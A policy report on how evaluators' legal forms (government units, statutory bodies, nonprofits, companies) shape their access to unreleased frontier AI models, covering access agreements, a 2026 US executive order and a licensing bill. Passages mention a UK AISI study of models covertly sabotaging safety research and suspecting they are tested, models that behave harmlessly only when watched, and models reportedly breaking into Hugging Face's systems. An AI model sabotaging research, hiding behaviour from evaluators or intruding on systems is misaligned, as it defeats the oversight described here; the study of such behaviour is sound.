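# How the legal form of a safety evaluator shapes its access to frontier AI models

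## Four legal forms and the evaluators that have them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build them include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Since 2023, outside evaluators have tested these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human guidance. The evaluators differ in legal form. Britain's is part of a ministry, and the European Union's is backed by a regulation. METR, in California, is a nonprofit, and Germany has a plan for a state-owned company. In most countries no law obliges developers to hand over unreleased models, so nearly all evaluators depend on developers to grant them access.

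### What an evaluator needs from a developer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why it isn't enough for an evaluator to buy access after a model's release, like any other customer. A released model has filters and has been trained to refuse some requests, so a poor score on virology questions may mean either that it doesn't know the answers or that it declines to give them. Developers also limit how many queries a customer can send, which can leave too few runs for a statistically sound result. The most serious problem is that the findings come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

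Developers now also use models inside their own companies before anyone outside sees them. Apollo Research, an evaluator founded in London, argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, and it called for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo has a commercial interest in such work, but Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has none, has also argued for testing at intervals across a model's life, including during training.

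An evaluator's legal form matters for access to models whose weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay on the developer's servers. It doesn't matter for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI needed nobody's permission to do so.

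For those, the developer decides both whether an evaluator gets access and how deep that access goes. Charnock and colleagues sort depth of access into three levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. For example, an evaluator can give an unreleased model a set of hacking exercises and count how many it solves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this level as typical of current third-party work. A developer can add to black-box access without exposing the model's internals. It can supply a "helpful-only" version, which never went through the training that teaches refusal. When the evaluator repeats the virology questions with this version, a wrong answer is better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The developer can also show the evaluator the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

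UK AISI's test for sabotage depended on that last kind of access. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them chances to covertly sabotage safety research. The team confirmed no case of sabotage. A model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, so they also counted how often each model raised that possibility in its reasoning or answers. With reasoning switched on, the Opus snapshot did so in 17.1% of cases and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The team had the full chain of thought for the Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5, so the finding of no confirmed sabotage is less well supported for GPT-5.

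Grey-box access gives an evaluator partial access to the model's internals. The evaluator can train the model further on data of its own choosing to find out whether a dangerous skill suppressed by safety training comes back. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change all the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. The evaluator can then build a probe, a small classifier built to detect the internal pattern associated with lying, and run it while the model denies knowing something. Apollo Research regards white-box access as necessary for evaluating models that can distinguish a test from real use, because such a model could look harmless in everything it writes.

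None of this requires giving the evaluator a copy of the weights, because a developer can offer white-box tools through a controlled interface or on its own premises. Deeper access still carries more risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can reveal its size and architecture. A developer that grants deep access is trusting the evaluator with trade secrets and, if the model is helpful-only, with a system that could be used to commit crimes.

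Documents and time matter as well. An evaluator with the developer's full internal test reports can check whether the company published only the results it obtained with safeguards switched on. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that such a short period will reveal obvious faults but leaves little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

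### The four forms

An evaluator's legal form determines who owns it, who can instruct it, who can sue it, which public-sector rules bind it, and what it takes to abolish it.

A departmental unit has no legal personality. It is legally part of the ministry or agency that houses it, so the state owns it and the responsible minister can instruct it. Anyone with a claim against it sues the department or the state. Its staff are public employees on public pay scales, procurement law applies to its contracts, and freedom-of-information law applies to its files. A minister can close it by administrative decision. Setting one up takes roughly the same step, which is why governments that wanted to act quickly have favoured this form.

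A statutory body gets its existence, duties or powers from legislation. The classic example is a nuclear regulator, a public body with its own legal personality. Claimants can sue it by name, and ministers can direct it only as far as its governing act allows. Public-sector rules usually apply, though the act can loosen them, for instance on pay. Abolishing the body normally takes another act.

A state-owned company is an ordinary private-law company whose shares belong to the state. In a German GmbH (a limited-liability company), the government as shareholder appoints the managing directors and can give them binding instructions. Claimants sue the company and normally cannot recover money from the state itself. The company employs people on private contracts, although audit and procurement rules tend to apply wherever public money is spent. The government closes the company by passing a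 shareholder's resolution to wind it up.

Nobody owns a nonprofit evaluator. Its board directs it within the limits of its charter and its contracts with developers and funders. It can be sued like any company, and it has no government treasury to pay the damages. Civil-service pay scales and freedom-of-information law do not apply to it. It closes when its board dissolves it or its money runs out, and charity law generally requires any remaining assets to go to charitable purposes.

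The word "statutory" can mean that a law establishes a body, that a law lets the body compel others, or that a law binds its staff to secrecy. A body can have one of these without the others. In June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it through fiscal 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would protect the centre from being abolished by memo, but would not by itself give it the right to demand a model. The EU AI Office has no legal personality apart from the European Commission, yet the EU AI Act backs it with powers of compulsion. CAISI's staff are already bound to secrecy, even though no act founded their centre, because US criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work.

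### Where the existing evaluators fit

| Evaluator | What it is in law | Closest form |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Departmental unit |
| CAISI (CAISSI since 2026) | Centre within NIST, part of the US Commerce Department | Departmental unit |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Departmental unit with statutory powers |
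| DE-AISI (Germany) | No permanent legal form yet | Undecided |
| INESIA (France) | Four existing bodies working together, no new legal entity | None of its own |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit of a statutory body |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unit of a state-funded research institute |
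| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | The Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | University centre with state funding |
| METR | US nonprofit | Nonprofit evaluator |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation with outside investors | For-profit company |

Half of the bodies in the table fit the four forms badly, and none is yet a state-owned company. The Asian institutes are part of host organizations that have legal personality, so the answers to the five questions mostly describe the host. The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 survey, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, lists Japan's promotion agency as the parent of the Japanese institute, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a statutory board, as a parent of the Singaporean one. The survey also calls the EU AI Office an outlier, since no other member of the network had regulatory powers,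 and expresses doubt that one office can win developers' trust while enforcing rules against them.

France went furthest to avoid creating a new organisation. INESIA joins the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government office of data specialists that serves regulators. INESIA is not a legal entity and cannot sign contracts, so a developer that wants an agreement has to make it with one or more of the members. Germany has begun in a similar way. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create DE-AISI, which for now draws on the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) found that the institute's mandate was still undecided in September and that four cities were competing to host it.

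In January 2026, Apollo changed from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. It had previously worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends its legal status to a project. Apollo Research (2026) said that it could not meet demand at scale as a nonprofit. It took money from investors, planned a separate arm to sell monitoring software for AI agents, and paid the nonprofit an independently assessed price for its intellectual property. The board had three seats at the time, including one for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The company had not yet decided what would happen to the old nonprofit. Unlike METR, Apollo now has owners, and some of its revenue may come from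 selling safety tools to the kind of company it evaluates.

### How the British and American institutes got their names

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. That November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its research would depend on access that leading companies had pledged to the taskforce and that ministers hoped they would extend. The government also promised to maintain funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. No act of Parliament established the institute, but it survived the change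 of government in July 2024, and the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It remains a directorate of the science ministry and now reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

CAISI has been less stable. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, as Wählisch notes, shifted its mission towards national security, innovation and American competitiveness. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI. Its leadership changed too. One director lasted only days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took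 over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help run the centre, and that three of its senior staff were to move and report to them. A month after that, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the reporting line to the White House as informal. The centre is still formally part of NIST. Because it is a departmental unit, none of these changes needed a vote in Congress.

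### Form, or something that travels with it?

The evidence so far does not show that the legal forms in the table explain who gets to test what. UK AISI and CAISI have the same legal form but little else in common. CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. CAISI still made new agreements in 2026 for pre-deployment testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Being the companies' home government may matter more for access than budget or legal form.

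METR has no government backing, but for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. UK AISI, a government body, did not have access to GPT-5's reasoning in its earlier sabotage test. The two exercises covered different models and served different purposes, so they are not a basis for ranking the two organisations, but they are evidence against a simple rule that government evaluators get deeper access.

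UK AISI's competence may also help explain its access. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the institute because it did the best work, rather than because it came first. This evidence is anecdotal, and companies have reason to praise a government body, but it fits the institute's record of hiring from the leading laboratories. An evaluator's legal form can make such hiring easier or harder, and so affect access indirectly.

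Access also does not amount to control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the ten member institutes did in three joint tests by the international network. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed test data and later whole tasks, but there is no documentation of it running a model. Singapore's university centre and Britain's government directorate led the 2025 exercise on AI agents together, so institutes evidently did not need to share a legal form to lead. However, these were joint exercises, in which institutes were not competing for access to unreleased models.

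Ten bodies that differ in so many ways are too few for statistics to separate the causes. Comparing bodies within one country, such as CAISI with METR or UK AISI with Apollo, helps because it holds nationality constant. It also helps to compare a single organisation before and after it changes legal form. Apollo's conversion is the first such change, and DE-AISI's eventual founding may be the next. In each case, the question is whether a developer would have treated the same people, with the same skills and the same government behind them, differently under another legal form.

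## Voluntary access agreements with government evaluators

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model. Both rely on agreements that companies can refuse. The US government has disclosed what kinds of models CAISI receives and where it can test them, but not how long CAISI keeps them or how either side can end the arrangement.

### Who signs, and what they sign

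A departmental unit has no legal personality, so its parent department or agency has to make the agreement. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, makes agreements for CAISI, and the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology makes them for UK AISI. This gives developers some continuity, because their counterparty has stayed the same even though CAISI has changed its name twice since its first agreements. But the agreement is with a whole department, whose head can change the evaluator's instructions or managers at any time.

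These agreements usually take the form of a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which records what two sides intend to do and normally is not enforceable in court. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), agreeing to give it access to major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

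American government laboratories, including NIST, can also use a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress created in 1986. The laboratory and a company each contribute staff, equipment or data to a specified research project. The company may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the company. A CRADA is not a procurement contract, so the laboratory can choose its partner without holding a tender. The two sides agree in advance who will own any inventions, and the law lets them keep some results confidential for up to five years. NIST used CRADAs for the AI testing consortium it launched in 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations.

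An MOU is simpler for a two-week test of a single model. A CRADA makes more sense when the evaluator and developer build something together that both will want to own or reuse, such as a new testing method. CAISI can sign CRADAs because it belongs to a federal laboratory. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an August 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes suggestions that the government move CAISI to another department or into the White House. A White House office is not a laboratory, so if the centre moved there, it would probably have only MOUs.

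### What CAISI receives and what it gives back

NIST gave the fullest public account of the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, its 5 May 2026 announcement that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the centre's partners. NIST did not specify whether the three new agreements were MOUs or CRADAs. It said the government had renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships continued under "updated MOUs".

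NIST did not publish the old or new agreements, so outsiders cannot compare their terms. But their stated purpose has shifted since 2024, when NIST emphasised safety improvements. In 2026 it still mentioned voluntary product improvements, but it also wanted the government to understand AI capabilities and how the United States compared with its competitors.

Developers often give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. NIST's announcement does not mention access to raw chains of thought, further training or weights. CAISI may therefore only be able to query these models, or some companies may give it deeper access than others.

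By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That is a large number for a centre with roughly 30 staff, but it is hard to interpret. NIST gave the figure just after mentioning both pre-release tests and post-release assessments, and did not break it down by company, length or depth. Forty short runs of a standard set of hacking exercises would be much less informative than ten month-long studies.

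The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. To find out whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, an evaluator needs questions whose correct answers are secret, and it cannot send those to a company's ordinary servers. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Gold that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Government evaluators have this advantage because they have security clearances and secure facilities. The American government also routinely clears private contractors, so a company or nonprofit could in principle do this work if an agency sponsored it.

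Staff from other parts of government can join an evaluation. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes and which consists of national-security specialists from several agencies. A developer that signs with CAISI may therefore have its model examined by people from agencies with which it has no agreement. NIST did not disclose what limits apply to their use of the results.

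In return for access, the developer gets test findings, which can be useful. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

NIST has published nothing on notice periods, on deleting a model after testing, or on what either side owes the other if it leaves the agreement. The companies also have no assurance that the government will do its part. According to Gold, NIST deleted the May announcement after a few days at the request of the White House, which feared a conflict with a planned executive order. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies. The agreements survived, but for a time CAISI, the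 companies' official point of contact, could not speak for the government.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a second route to unreleased models in an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which runs American signals intelligence) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set it up. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

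The agencies had to develop classified benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

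The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to those partners, and the public release may come later. If a developer wants banks and power companies to have a model on 1 October, the government could have it from about 1 September. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls the reduction the most significant change in the final version. The American maximum is close to the minimum of 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. A developer that gave the government only three days would still be within the order's terms.

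Because the benchmarks cover only cyberattacks, a model that was unremarkable at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens might never qualify. CAISI could still test for that ability under its own agreements, which concern national security more broadly.

The order gives developers little legal security. It requires "appropriate" safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against hackers and insiders, but leaves the terms to the framework. It also rules out any enforceable right against the United States, so a company whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order itself and would need another basis, such as a binding agreement or a statute. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that the government can change the criteria without the public consultation normal for federal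 standards.

Under a further clause, the section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

### What the August framework added

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so participants have worked largely from memory. The public knows about the framework from people who were briefed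 on the meetings.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reports that the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. These safeguards are useful to a developer worried about theft.

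Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they plan to release. This avoids spending a short review on a model that will soon change, but it means evaluators find serious problems when fixing them is most expensive. It also does nothing for models that developers use internally for months before release, which Apollo Research and UK AISI want tested more.

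A month later, companies still did not know who would review their models or how to start the process. In a second *Scoop* (2026), published in September, one person told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to trusting companies to recognise one when they made it. The framework also lacked a procedure for reporting incidents publicly, even though OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

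An official defended the secrecy by saying that unclassified material need not be public. The order has a good reason to make the benchmarks secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. That reason does not apply to rules about confidentiality, storage or the choice of partners. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy also creates a practical problem for smaller developers, since companies that the government had not briefed would, as Semafor noted, have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

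### Which agency does the testing

The order has the NSA's director decide which models are covered, but it doesn't name an agency to carry out the 30-day review. The framework reportedly leaves the review to officials from several offices. Gold found that officials were still divided in late August. Some wanted testing to go through the NSA, which already works with CAISI. Others argued that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Much of the industry also preferred CAISI because of its technical expertise and existing agreements.

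Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and that they expected CAISI to keep evaluating models inside government. Developers may therefore face two overlapping reviews, one under their CAISI agreements and another under the framework.

The White House has taken a larger part in running CAISI. The commerce secretary invited Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it, according to a report by The Information relayed by Reuters. Their offices had asked OpenAI in June 2026 to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A company that agreed to let a technical centre examine its models now has to assume that the results may reach the people who decide whether to press it to delay a release. The results can reach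 them easily because CAISI is a unit of the Commerce Department and no law keeps its findings from the rest of the executive branch.

### Voluntary in law, less so in practice

Critics who call the American system voluntary in name only mainly cite events from June and July 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns that users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic called the action overblown and technically unfounded, and returned the models to the market after weeks of negotiation. About two weeks after the Commerce directive, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model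 before its launch.

OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, its executives pointed out in a briefing that the voluntary framework did not yet exist. The broad release followed on 9 July, after what Axios called a green light from the administration. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that this amounted to a practice of government approval for releases. Later that month, sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would also need approval for the lists of organisations that get early access to their cybersecurity models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

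According to Quartz (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The text of the June order supports this account because it provides no penalty for companies that do not participate. Congress has also passed no licensing law.

However, most of the critics' evidence concerns model releases. The case that developers were coerced into giving evaluators access for testing is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic made their first agreements in 2024, long before the export-control order, and OpenAI was working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic had to withdraw its models. No developer is known to have suffered for refusing a CAISI test.

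The order leaves developers legally free to refuse, but the government's other powers make refusal risky. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies which stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. The department that houses CAISI also controls exports, and it has shown it can take a model off the market within days. These powers do not come from CAISI's legal form, so a state-owned company or a statutory laboratory in Washington would benefit from the same pressure if developers believed the government stood behind it.

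The administration still prefers promises to legislation. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, was not among them.

### How UK AISI obtained access

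Britain could not apply comparable pressure, since most of the leading developers are American. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic made political promises to give the British government early or priority access to their models. But Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had yet to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their newest models before release. The institute could not penalize them. By the end of that year, it and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

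The published British documents give as little detail as the American ones. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, signed MOUs with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both are expressly non-binding and deal mostly with economic growth and the use of AI in public services. Neither contains a timetable for testing a given model or a list of what the developer must supply. The institute and the company keep the working terms of each evaluation private.

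Developers say they gain expert testing that helps them fix their products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic gave a similar account of its work with the British and American institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing. A company can also point to an outside test when customers or politicians ask whether a model is safe. These benefits depend on the testers being good, which fits what developers told the Centre for Future Generations.

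Levi and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the British government had a more institutionalised role in evaluating models than the American framework provided for, even though British testing was also voluntary. That was a fair description, since UK AISI had a larger staff and an established routine, but the institute had no right to receive new models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute regained access after 17 days, and only legislation could give it the power to compel companies to share their models.

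## How nonprofit evaluators obtain access

A nonprofit evaluator depends on developers to invite it, and has no government minister to press its case if they refuse. METR and Apollo Research have both tested unreleased models from leading companies by invitation. Apollo's conversion into a for-profit company did not change this, because it had no legal right to access before or after. American legislators now want to add a second route, in which the government licenses private evaluators and requires the largest developers to hire one.

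### Access by invitation

In an invited evaluation, the developer picks the evaluator and largely sets the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that these terms are usually set in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers also largely control who pays and how people interpret the results. Many contributors to the two papers, including some at METR and Apollo, evaluate AI for a living and so have reason to criticize the terms, but the record supports them at least on the question of time.

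Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator that notices something odd late in such a test can ask for an extension, but the developer has no duty to delay the model's release.

The choice of version also matters, since a result holds only for the version tested. Suppose a developer hands over a snapshot on 1 March, trains the model for another two weeks and releases it on 20 March. The evaluator's report describes the snapshot, and only the developer knows how much the released model differs from it. Access to documents is even harder to negotiate, because an outsider who has never seen a list of the company's internal tests cannot ask for the one that went badly.

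An invitation can still give an evaluator extensive access. For its early 2026 risk report, METR tested four companies' internal models. But each company had to agree, and if one declined next time, METR could do little more than publish a report on the other three.

Outsiders seldom learn what access a developer refused. Published evaluations are ones that a developer allowed, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has little reason to publicize a refusal. The public knows that UK AISI lacked access to GPT-5's reasoning because the team disclosed this as a limitation of its study.

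Kalkar and colleagues distinguish evaluations that a company opts into from those that it commissions and pays for. Paid evaluators have an obvious conflict of interest because they want the next contract, but unpaid evaluators have a similar problem because they want access to the next model. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work that calls this structural capture, meaning that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their access, even if nobody at the company asks them to.

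Their framework also helps explain what charitable funding can and can't do for a nonprofit. They treat a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls while the grant lasts, and free credits from a model provider as only partly the evaluator's own, because the provider can withdraw them. A grant can therefore pay for an evaluator's staff and computers, but it can't secure access to an unreleased model. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the resources it ran on were never more than partly independent. METR's circumstances are very different, but it also designs its own tests and runs them on models that someone else can switch off.

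In September 2026, under political and public pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. This would meet several of the complaints about time and documents, because an embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months and find out which internal tests exist. But Kalkar and colleagues are wary because the evaluator would still work on the company's terms, and they report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun. The promise also gives nonprofits no particular advantage. Anthropic later set up an evaluation practice with Accenture, a large consulting firm.

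### Did government evaluators get more?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 allows a fairly clean comparison between a government evaluator and a nonprofit one. UK AISI and Apollo, which was then still a nonprofit project, each had less than a week with the model. Apollo was founded in London, so the two don't differ in nationality. Being part of a government did not give UK AISI a comfortable amount of time, although Anthropic may have given the two organisations different depths of access.

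METR, a nonprofit, got better access to OpenAI's models than UK AISI did, since it later saw the kind of reasoning that UK AISI had lacked for GPT-5. OpenAI may have trusted METR with more, or it may have become more willing to share reasoning by then. METR's access is harder to compare with CAISI's because NIST has said so little about how deep CAISI's access goes.

### What a nonprofit can offer, and what it lacks

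A developer has some reasons to prefer a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. METR cannot fine a company, and its findings don't pass automatically to an official who can take a model off the market, whereas CAISI's could. A company that wants an honest opinion about an awkward result may therefore find it easier to ask METR.

Speed is another possible advantage. A nonprofit can sign a contract as soon as its managers agree, and it can hire without a civil-service competition. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues more generally that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. The argument is plausible, but it has little bearing on access, because the developer's release date determines the schedule of most tests and a quick evaluator can still receive the model late.

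A nonprofit can also work for several governments at once. In principle, a developer could then host one long evaluation instead of a short one for each government, and all of the governments would receive the results. This would suit countries without their own testing institute. The governments would have to trust an evaluator that none of them controlled, and the developer would have to let the evaluator share its findings.

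A nonprofit has no classified threat information of its own. It can test whether a model answers published virology questions correctly, but it may not know which step a real weapons programme is stuck on. If an agency sponsored security clearances for the nonprofit's staff, the nonprofit would depend on that agency.

If METR told a developer that a model was unsafe, the developer would also have no legal duty to respond, and no official would have a duty to read the report. METR can only persuade developers to grant access. Like UK AISI, it can offer useful bug reports and a reassuring outside test. These are good reasons to agree when a company expects to do well, but weaker ones when it is behind schedule or suspects that the results will be bad, which is when an outside test would be most useful.

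Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the strongest independent work comes from small organisations such as METR, Apollo and Transluce that "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". As a remedy, she proposes independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private evaluators licensed by the government. She developed the idea with colleagues at Fathom, which promotes it. She prefers licensing private bodies to just giving CAISI more money because adequate safety tests do not yet exist, and she expects a market of verifiers to attract the investment and talent needed to invent them.

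### Access by licence

The most detailed plan for IVOs is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that version as pending in committee.

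A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license the IVOs. Any person or organisation could apply, so the licence would not depend on legal form. An applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods up to date. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and report where its money came from. METR has no owners, which should help, but a nonprofit's donors can have stakes in AI companies. Apollo would have to explain its investors and its plans to sell monitoring software.

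Only a "very large" developer would have to hire an IVO. The term covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, points out that this would exempt a research company that had spent far more than $10 billion but had not yet sold anything. He wants Congress to apply the rule to any company that meets either condition.

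Once hired, the IVO would have a legal right, which METR has never had, to timely access on request to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. The developer could impose only narrow confidentiality and security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. That is roughly a fifth of daily income for a developer just over the revenue threshold, but less than 1% for one earning $50 billion a year, which would worry more about a court order to comply.

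The right is broad, but its purpose is to assess the developer's safety framework, governance and handling of risk. Hadfield described the June draft as providing for a crash test of the products. The July text is closer to an inspection of the developer, in which the inspector may also test the models. It does not require an IVO's approval before each release. An IVO that wanted access to an unreleased model would have to show that testing it was reasonably necessary. This should often be easy, since the duties also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally.

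The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk even if they agree on everything the model can do.

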